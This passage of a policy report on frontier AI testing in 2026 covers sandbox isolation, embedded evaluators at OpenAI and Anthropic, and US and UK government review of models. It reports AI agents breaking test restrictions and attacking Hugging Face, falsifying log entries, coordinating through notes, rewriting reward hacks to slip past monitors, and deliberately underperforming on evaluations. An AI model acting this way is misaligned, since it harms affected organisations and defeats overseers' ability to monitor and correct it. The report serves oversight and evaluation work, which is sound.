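Isolation has to cover everything an agent can reach, including the internal services it uses and the other agents in the test. It should also have several layers. Two layers that each fail once in 100 attempts will both fail only once in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but the second layer adds no protection against a flaw that defeats both. OpenAI now uses separate network controls around each virtual computer and around the larger system that contains it. Anthropic's case shows that evaluators also need to test the isolation before a run starts instead of relying on a supplier's description.

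Agents should have only the credentials and permissions they need for the task. Before July, many of OpenAI's research jobs shared a login for an internal service. A separate, short-lived credential for each run would limit what one agent could do with it and make misuse easier to trace. Evaluators should also keep any credentials that work outside the test away from the agents.

Tests also need to be monitored while they run. AISI's general security monitoring eventually noticed its agents' activity, but a system built for the test could have flagged or blocked it sooner. Monitors need records that the agents cannot alter. METR found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it reviewed, all of them apparently small experiments. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors use. The two organisations may have been looking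 at different records, but evaluators should establish before a test begins whether agents can alter the records its monitors rely on.

Monitoring is of little use if nobody has the authority to stop a test. The person on call needs to be able to stop one on suspicion, without first proving harm. Restarting should require approval from someone who understands both the security problem and the model's behaviour. At OpenAI, staff repaired the technical damage from early July without recognising what the agents' communication meant, and the tests resumed two days later. The company is now writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve its restart.

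False alarms will sometimes interrupt harmless tests. An outside evaluator with four days to examine a model could easily lose a day this way, so developers should extend the testing window to make up for any stoppage. Otherwise, evaluators will be under pressure to ignore doubtful alerts.

Testers should also be required to report incidents, starting inside their own organisation. An OpenAI team saw warning signs in May, but the leaders handling the July incident did not understand the importance of those signs. Affected outsiders need to know quickly so they can replace stolen credentials and look for further damage. Anthropic contacted the three organisations three days after identifying the incidents and was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account. Other evaluators can then learn from a public report, which can leave out technical details that would help an attacker.

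### Whether testing before release comes too late

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues in a post quoted by Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He expects harm as early as training or internal tests.

OpenAI never intended to release the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so testing models only before release would not have covered it. The behaviour had appeared earlier, during training on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet could not open some linked files and tried to break through its internet restrictions. On 12 May, another agent could not find a protein database file and left a note asking other agents for it.

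These were training runs, in which a developer changes a model's behavior by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during one of the runs that produced the research model. Some of these attempts had earned rewards, so training had probably made the model more likely to look for such shortcuts by the time OpenAI tested its hacking skills in July.

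None of the incidents above happened during ordinary internal use, when employees use a model for work such as programming or research. METR's warning about rogue deployments inside AI companies concerned what agents could do, so the case for testing before internal use is partly an inference from what happened in training and tests.

Hobbhahn's claim goes too far if it means that release no longer matters much. A beginner who wants help with a biological weapon cannot use a model that exists only inside a company, unless someone steals it. Release gives the model to far more people, some of whom will try to misuse it. These dangers still call for tests shortly before release. Apollo also has a financial interest in the argument, since it sells evaluations and would get more work from earlier testing.

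Earlier testing could cause harm, because both OpenAI's attack and Anthropic's break-ins happened during internal tests. If developers ran the same tests earlier, they would be running dangerous experiments on models they understood even less. Anthropic's cases also show that a model can do damage without harmful aims of its own if it follows an instruction to attack while misunderstanding where it is.

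Developers could start with safer checks. They could search training records for cases where agents exceeded their limits, then give the model impossible tasks in a sealed environment to see whether it stops or looks for a way around the rules. They could allow internal use gradually, and run hacking tests without safeguards only after checking the containment against a model of similar ability. They would have to repeat the checks during training, because a model that behaves well at one checkpoint may not at the next.

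OpenAI's records suggest that such checks could have given weeks of warning, although the company found the pattern with monitors it had improved after the incident. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, thinks that earlier testing, stronger isolation and monitoring would all help, but that none would reliably contain a model much smarter than the people guarding it.

Outside evaluators can do little of this if they see only a model's answers, and only shortly before release. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out that the risks of internal use also depend on the developer's monitoring, security controls and working practices. An evaluator who tests a finished model through an API sees almost none of these.

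## What evaluators working inside the companies can check

In an embedded assessment, evaluators from another organisation work inside an AI developer, usually in its offices, where they can use its internal systems, question its staff and read its documents. In most outside tests, evaluators can use the model only through an API. They can test whether the model can write a working exploit, but they learn almost nothing about whether the company would notice if one of its own agents used that exploit on the company's servers.

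In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers start with at least three subjects: monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, limits on what those agents can access, and the alignment of models throughout training and use.

### Questions that require inside access

A monitor protects a company only if it covers what an agent is doing, detects harmful behaviour and alerts a person in time. Companies publish some figures on their monitoring, but outsiders cannot easily interpret them. For example, OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of traffic, yet its monitors for written reasoning did not run on the cyber tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. In a million agent runs, 0.1 per cent is 1,000 runs, which is enough to include an entire hacking test. An evaluator with access to the monitoring system can find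 out which activity it misses.

Accuracy figures also depend on the test conditions. Anthropic found that its monitoring of training reliably caught around 90 per cent of known "reward hacks", in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. But when a model could read the monitor's reasoning and rewrite its hack several times, around 40 per cent of the hacks fell below the monitor's threshold for a serious hack. Anthropic considers that condition unrealistically hostile. To judge whether it is, an evaluator would need to know what agents inside the company can learn about the monitors.

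Inside access also lets evaluators follow a model through training. While OpenAI was training o3 by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for good results), the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2 per cent to more than 20 per cent, according to research that Charnock and colleagues cite. Apollo Research has warned that signs of scheming can increase during training and then vanish from the model's written reasoning. In that case, an evaluator who received only the final checkpoint would miss them. With a series of checkpoints, the evaluator could see when the behaviour appeared and look at the training data used just before.

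Working on site can also be safer for the developer because it reduces the risk of stolen login details. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. In its own office, the developer can supply the computers, supervise the evaluators and check what they take away.

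Evaluators working inside an AI company may overhear conversations or see projects unrelated to their work, and companies worry that they could carry secrets to a rival. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor, like the one year that some American bank examiners must wait before working for a bank they supervised. They point out that with a strict enough rule, evaluators might pose less risk than the company's own employees, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

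### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an assessment into seven questions, which also make it easier to compare what companies have offered.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring, limits on agents, alignment, other areas | At least monitoring, limits on agents and alignment |
| How do they get information? | Systems, staff, documents | All of these, with the access of employees who do similar work |
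| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish agreed work, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments happen? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous work, with special investigations after serious incidents |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreed beforehand, with editorial control for evaluators |
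| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board |

Evaluators need several sources of information because any one of them can mislead. Suppose a company's policy requires staff to deal with serious alerts within 30 minutes, but some alerts wait for hours. An evaluator who read only the policy would conclude that the system works. The alert records would show how long staff took, and the people on call could explain the delays.

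The case for a continuous presence is that companies change their models, tools and monitors so often that findings soon go out of date. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and federal examiners are always on site at the largest American banks. But evaluators who stay for years may become too friendly with the staff, so Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company regularly review their findings.

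Short reviews are easier to arrange, but a developer that chooses the date may invite evaluators when it expects a good result. Unannounced visits would avoid this, as they do in food hygiene and nuclear safeguards inspections. They would be hard to organise at an AI company, which may need time to vet evaluators and prepare secure computers.

The paper considers letting developers withdraw from a review before its findings are published. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the worst results, and readers would learn only that a review had happened. The paper instead recommends a much narrower right to redact sensitive information, with evaluators stating whether the redactions affect their conclusions. It also recommends that developers give reasons whenever they refuse a request for information.

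### The first three reviews

METR and Redwood Research carried out the early embedded work, on a small scale.

| | METR at Anthropic | Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | Monitoring review at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | March | July and August | 21 July to 11 August |
| Staff | One person | Three people | Two people, one each from METR and Redwood |
| Time | Three weeks | Six days on site, two of them planned at first | Three weeks |
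| Scope | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | What the agents did and why | Monitoring of internal agents |
| Access | Direct testing of internal monitoring systems | Transcripts, and answers to questions about them; no use of the main model involved | Internal code, documents and some technical staff |
| Publication | Public findings, with some supporting details left out | Detailed report; OpenAI could redact most non-public information, and METR could explain the effect | Broad summary; evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |

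Both reviews of monitoring found weaknesses that the companies had not known about. METR thought one of the problems at Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. These findings are the best evidence so far that people on site can find problems that API testers would miss, although they come from two short exercises by closely connected evaluators.

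Anthropic fixed one weakness within 24 hours of METR finding it. The agreement apparently had no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic declined to fix something, and a follow-up was only tentatively planned. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this when they published their summary on 22 October, according to CNA. The summary covers OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and the company was already expanding that monitoring during the review.

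OpenAI received a 61-page report from that review, and the public got a summary ten weeks after the review ended. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future evaluations. The review ended about seven weeks before OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, so the summary's publication in October does not show that outsiders kept their access after the dismissals.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how quickly a narrow question can come to need more time than planned. The team found limitations in the transcripts it first received and asked for a fuller set, and OpenAI agreed to two further visits. Even so, the researchers estimated that around 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the records. They also used roughly $400,000 of API credits to have AI agents analyse the material, equal to 4 per cent of CAISI's yearly appropriation.

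### Altman's promise and the November agreements

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators with "ongoing access", including desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his company.

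OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company says they support its commitments under the White House Accord, which it signed in September.

| Assessor | What it examines | Time and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the safeguards on themselves or their successors | Six people for four months; two public reports |
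| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Free to set priorities within the agreed access; a further monitoring review depends on agreeing its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; about eight more weeks intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

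Apollo's part involves six people for four months, or about 520 working days, which is much more than the three earlier reviews, which together took no more than about 65 working days on site. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

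Transluce's work addresses the separate risk that a company's own alignment tests miss a serious problem. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in Hacker-Opus, an experimental model, although it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the team will check how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

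All four organisations get some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring records and technical documents, depending on the assessment. OpenAI can still withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and Transluce is limited to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

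The rules on talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

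Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that staff routinely dismiss a certain kind of alert. If the records support this, Apollo can publish it. If the only evidence is what the engineer said, OpenAI can refuse to confirm it, and Apollo may then report that the company refused and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having mistaken gossip published, but it also lets the company withhold what staff know but haven't written down, which is what makes interviews useful.

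OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions, according to the terms quoted by thezvi. METR and Redwood did not have that right in their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limit because one such model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

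Many safety researchers think these terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. In October, METR wrote that outside researchers should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

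Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to take back quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. Both men are in a dispute with the company, and the owner of Mother Jones, another critic of the agreements, is suing it over copyright. But anyone can check the critics' main point by comparing the published terms with the promise.

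OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

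The lack of standards is a fair reason for trying different arrangements, but Altman set a standard himself when he compared the evaluators to employees. Employees would find it hard to do their jobs if they could not read the company's messages and their colleagues needed approval to speak to them. The agreements are still a clear improvement on API testing. thezvi welcomes the investigations as useful and acknowledges that nobody forced OpenAI to allow them, but insists that they do not fulfil the pledge.

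thezvi's other objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is slightly too strong, since Apollo will test claims about how OpenAI's models behave in internal use. But nobody has the job of checking, for instance, whether staff stop a test when the company's rules require it. Transluce's planned second assessment would come closer, because it would cover how test results inform decisions to release a model.

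Neither Transluce nor Apollo could have completed its work by early December 2026, because Transluce's six weeks could not end before Christmas and Apollo's four months run until at least mid-March 2027. thezvi's account of 28 November describes the original terms, with no changes since the announcement.

### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic announced that its first partner would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Faculty would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises evaluators "access comparable to an employee's" and wants them to verify that it keeps its safety commitments. This task is broader than that of any of OpenAI's four assessors. Anthropic says many of the details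 are still being worked out, so the arrangement is harder to judge than OpenAI's published terms.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in such assessments and in building the capacity to do them. Spread evenly, each company's $1 billion would be $200 million a year, or 20 times CAISI's yearly appropriation.

Accenture also does a lot of other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large firms adopt Claude, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on it, according to Anthropic (2025). Accenture therefore makes money when its clients trust Claude, and a damaging report by Faculty could hurt sales elsewhere in Accenture. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture had announced a similar partnership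 with OpenAI a few days earlier. Working with both makes Accenture less dependent on either, but it still benefits when businesses trust AI.

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. One of their minimum conditions was that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture seems unlikely to meet that condition.

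Anthropic pays Accenture directly, citing the importance and urgency of the work, but says that funding should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. It was also in talks with METR about METR joining part of the programme with its own money. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the Accenture deal is not exclusive and that Anthropic promised to name more evaluators. An evaluator without commercial ties who examined the same systems would be the best check on Faculty's conclusions.

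### Whether embedded work takes evaluators away from capability tests

Most embedded assessments so far have examined alignment and safeguards rather than dangerous capabilities. Since few people can do either kind of work, an evaluator who spends months inside one company may be unavailable when another releases a model. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation organisations may have to move staff away from pre-release testing, though they expect growing demand to eventually increase the number of evaluators.

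Apollo's 520 days at OpenAI could instead have covered eight tests of new models, if three people spent AEF-1's 20 business days on each, or 60 working days per test. This trade-off is real for Apollo, which gave up on a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 for lack of time, even if a larger staff would not have extended the few days Anthropic allowed.

METR has so far continued to do both. Its list of publications for 2026 includes pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, the second after its summer work at OpenAI. It also includes two tests of internal monitoring and four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or report sections. Two of those reviews concern automated research, which is a dangerous capability. The list doesn't include a pre-release evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, but it is not a complete record of METR's work, since it omits the Hugging Face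 investigation.

The effect also depends on which danger is being tested. None of OpenAI's four assessors specialises in biology. The four don't include SecureBio, which does, or Irregular, which tests hacking skills. The agreements therefore take few people away from biological and cyber tests, but they also don't give SecureBio more than its four days with a model like Astra. Competition for staff is strongest in tests of autonomy and scheming, where METR and Apollo do much of the outside work.

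Embedded evaluators could improve capability tests directly if companies asked them to. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers might let people on site use model versions or see training materials that they would never send over the internet. Evaluators could then train a helpful-only model further on a secure computer, or read the records of the developer's own tests to see how hard its staff had tried to bring out a dangerous skill. Being on site would also let them begin weeks before the final checkpoint was ready.

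Alignment work can also help evaluators interpret capability tests. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly on evaluations and evade monitors designed to detect this. If a model can do that, a low score on a hacking or biology test is reassuring only when evaluators have other evidence that the model tried. Apollo's study of training and METR's search through OpenAI's largest training run could provide some of that evidence for the models that OpenAI lets them see.

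## How governments have directed and restricted testing

Like private evaluators, government testers need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model, but they also answer to politicians. In 2026 the Trump administration removed the head of CAISI and told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. It also let the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decide which models qualify for a new government review. In September it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until American officials had tested them.

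### CAISI's agreements and its lost director

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements. The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from the Biden administration. They gave NIST access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for informing the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 5 May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

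Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. Few private evaluators could match these conditions. But the public cannot tell from the number of evaluations how long each one took, how thorough it was or what it found.

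Later in May, the Commerce Department removed its web section on the three new agreements and gave no explanation, Transformer reports. White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI testing, according to unnamed sources cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

The White House had already removed one CAISI director, Collin Burns, in April, four days after he took the job. Some officials, speaking anonymously, believed the removal was due to the administration's feud with Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. Chris Fall, who was running the centre by early May, resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was still CAISI's acting director, according to Associated Press.

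CAISI also had little say in the government's most important decisions about particular models. By July, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. If this account is right, the government made the decision largely without using the technical evidence it had from its own testers.

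### What the June executive order set up

Trump called off the first signing of the executive order because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He signed a version on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers to submit models.

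The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead this work. They have to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI. For a developer that chooses to take part, the process has five steps:

1. During development, the developer asks the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model".
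2. Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities with the classified benchmarks. The director of the NSA decides whether it crosses the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". The terms have to protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.
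4. The government and the developer together select the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.
5. The developer decides when to release the model more widely. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could comply with the order by giving the government access for three days. A full 30 days contains 20 to 22 weekdays, which would meet AEF-1's benchmark of 20 business days. The period ends when trusted partners receive the model, so the government could have more time before the public release if the developer starts with a limited release.

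The process also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service sees further gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly or the review is too short to find the risks. The order provides no new funding. A government store of sensitive details about models would also be a target for spies.

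The order attaches no consequence to a bad result, so a developer may still release a model that the NSA finds can break into well-defended systems. However, the government has powers outside the order, and it has used export controls against Anthropic. A company deciding whether to submit its next model has to consider that officials might use those powers again, so the scheme may be less voluntary in practice than on paper.

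### The halt to CAISI's public reports

About a week after Trump signed the order, the administration officials implementing it told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they did so. Unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times article identify National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. Other officials resented his growing influence and thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

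The halt is well established. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre was still not publishing. Only anonymous sources have said who gave the instruction and why. The reported reason has become less convincing, because officials finished the framework in early August but the reports did not resume.

CAISI continued to test models during the halt, so the government still had the information. Outside researchers lost access to it, because CAISI is a civilian agency and had been able to share its findings with them. OpenAI sided with CAISI and asked for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said CAISI was capable of sophisticated testing. His view is useful because OpenAI has worked with the centre, but the company also has reason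 to prefer a tester it knows, and that cannot stop a release, to security agencies that might delay one.

### The unpublished August framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Unnamed sources told Politico that the reviews would cover only the most advanced American models and exempt cheaper ones.

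The framework was still confidential in September. CBS News reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because Sam Altman mentioned it in an interview and called the process "productive". A company whose review had gone badly could have chosen not to disclose it.

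OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 31 days after the official said the framework was final. That left just enough time for a 30-day review under the finished framework, but nobody has published the dates of any review. It is also unclear whether the NSA designated Astra a covered model. OpenAI had placed Astra in its own highest cyber category, so the threshold for covered models would have to be very high to exclude it.

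The legal group Protect Democracy requested records about the framework and sued to get them. The government produced 132 pages, almost entirely redacted, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The pages revealed little except that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The lawsuit was continuing in mid-September.

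### CAISI's move towards the White House

In September Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and federal bodies adopted the term. NIST's page about its AI work, *Super intelligence* (2017), has had that title since at least 30 September 2026. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the new name does not by itself change what the centre may test or publish.

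The changes in who directs the centre matter more. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, none of whom comes from the Commerce Department.

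Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a 12 October report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. An unnamed White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. On 8 November Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer Associated Press's specific questions.

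The two reports broadly agree and rely on different anonymous sources, so a closer link between the centre and the White House is likely. They do not show whether the centre's formal place in the Commerce Department has changed.

Supporters of the move argue that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. The case for prominence is fairly strong because CAISI played little part in the decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. Testers who work beside the people making such decisions may find it easier to explain a result before the decision is made. The case for funding is weaker because Congress sets the centre's budget, although a president could ask for a larger one.

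Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would be in charge. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding. But the White House removed one director after four days, so his successors have reason to worry about delivering unwelcome results. If the centre published its reports, outsiders could at least compare its findings with those of other evaluators.

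### How AISI lost and regained access

Britain has no major AI developer, and AISI tests American companies' models before release under voluntary agreements. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic bypassed the institute for the first time when it released Claude Mythos 5.1. The table shows which parts of the episode named officials have confirmed.

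| Date in 2026 | On the record | From unnamed or second-hand sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. AISI's director later wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to it | A White House request led Anthropic to withhold the model |
| 3 September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested beforehand | |
| 22 September | Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | The White House had asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until US authorities had tested them |
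| 12 October | AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | The White House had reversed its policy after Narayan lobbied it |

The evidence for the American request is good, although no named official has confirmed it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites Politico's report that the request came from Cairncross's office. According to Business Standard, a British official separately confirmed the Politico report to Bloomberg. A senior US official defended the request to Politico as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

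AISI's early access to Astra seems to contradict this, but the policy may only have required US officials to review models first. OpenAI had submitted Astra to the US government, so those officials may have finished before AISI began. Otherwise, the policy was newer or less consistent than the official claimed. The executive order also puts the US government ahead of "other trusted partners" but does not specify whether a foreign testing institute can be one of them.

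The reason AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 is less certain. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which draws on The Telegraph's reporting, attributes the decision to the White House request. British officials quoted by the Financial Times instead saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The cause affects how Britain should respond, since AISI could negotiate a firmer agreement with Anthropic but could not expect the company to defy its own government.

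METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, so the September models still had some outside testing despite the request. But METR focuses on autonomy and AI research, so its work cannot simply replace AISI's cyber tests.

It is also uncertain how much access AISI has regained. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls the change a reversal of American policy. But Narayan spoke of working to "retain" access, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, and ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond the Mythos case. The only model he named came from Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request. AISI may well have regained access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models too, but he did not list the models it was testing.

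### The case for secrecy and for American tests first

Publishing some test results would help attackers. A report that a model can break into a certain kind of industrial controller, with enough detail for others to check the claim, could lead criminals to the same weakness. If the benchmarks were public, developers could also train their models on them, deliberately or not, and the scores would no longer measure what the models can do. The Semafor column adds that the reviews give the American government an early look at tools it could use for attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

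Testing at home first has a similar justification. The June order also created a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. If a new model can find hundreds of unknown flaws, the government and the companies that run essential services benefit from time to fix them before anyone else can use the model. Each organisation with access is also another place from which someone could steal the model.

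These reasons justify withholding some details temporarily, but they do not explain why the government keeps the whole framework secret. Officials could, without revealing any flaw, publish what kinds of models they test, who decides and how a developer can challenge the decision. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which wrote to the White House asking for the framework, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead counsel in Protect Democracy's case, argues that secret criteria invite corruption and allow mistakes that openness would prevent. Semafor's columnist, who largely defends the White House, concedes that nobody would accept secret methods for approving medicines.

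AISI's work on Astra is a good argument for a second, independent tester. The institute's September report described unrequested attacks of a kind that had not appeared in OpenAI's own test, without giving criminals a usable method. If American officials had been the only ones to test Astra, they might have found the same problem, but the public would probably not have heard about it because CAISI was not publishing.

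### The cost of delay

Advisers including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whoever ran it. Delay may even reduce safety, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and a late release may leave them exposed for longer. A month is also a long time for a company whose competitors release new models every few weeks.

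But the order sets no minimum review period and lets developers decline to take part, so it can hardly cause the delay Sacks fears unless officials pressure companies in other ways. Government testers can also work while a developer finishes its own tests and safeguards, so a review delays a release only if it continues after everything else is ready.

A more likely cause of delay is governments reviewing a model one after another. Suppose a developer has a nearly finished model 35 days before its planned launch. If the American government takes the full 30 days and AISI has to wait, AISI gets five days, although its expert tests can take several weeks. Giving AISI 28 days would delay the launch by 23 days. If AISI could start one week after the Americans, it would have 28 days without delaying the launch, and US officials would still have a head start on the most urgent problems.

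### How reliable voluntary access is

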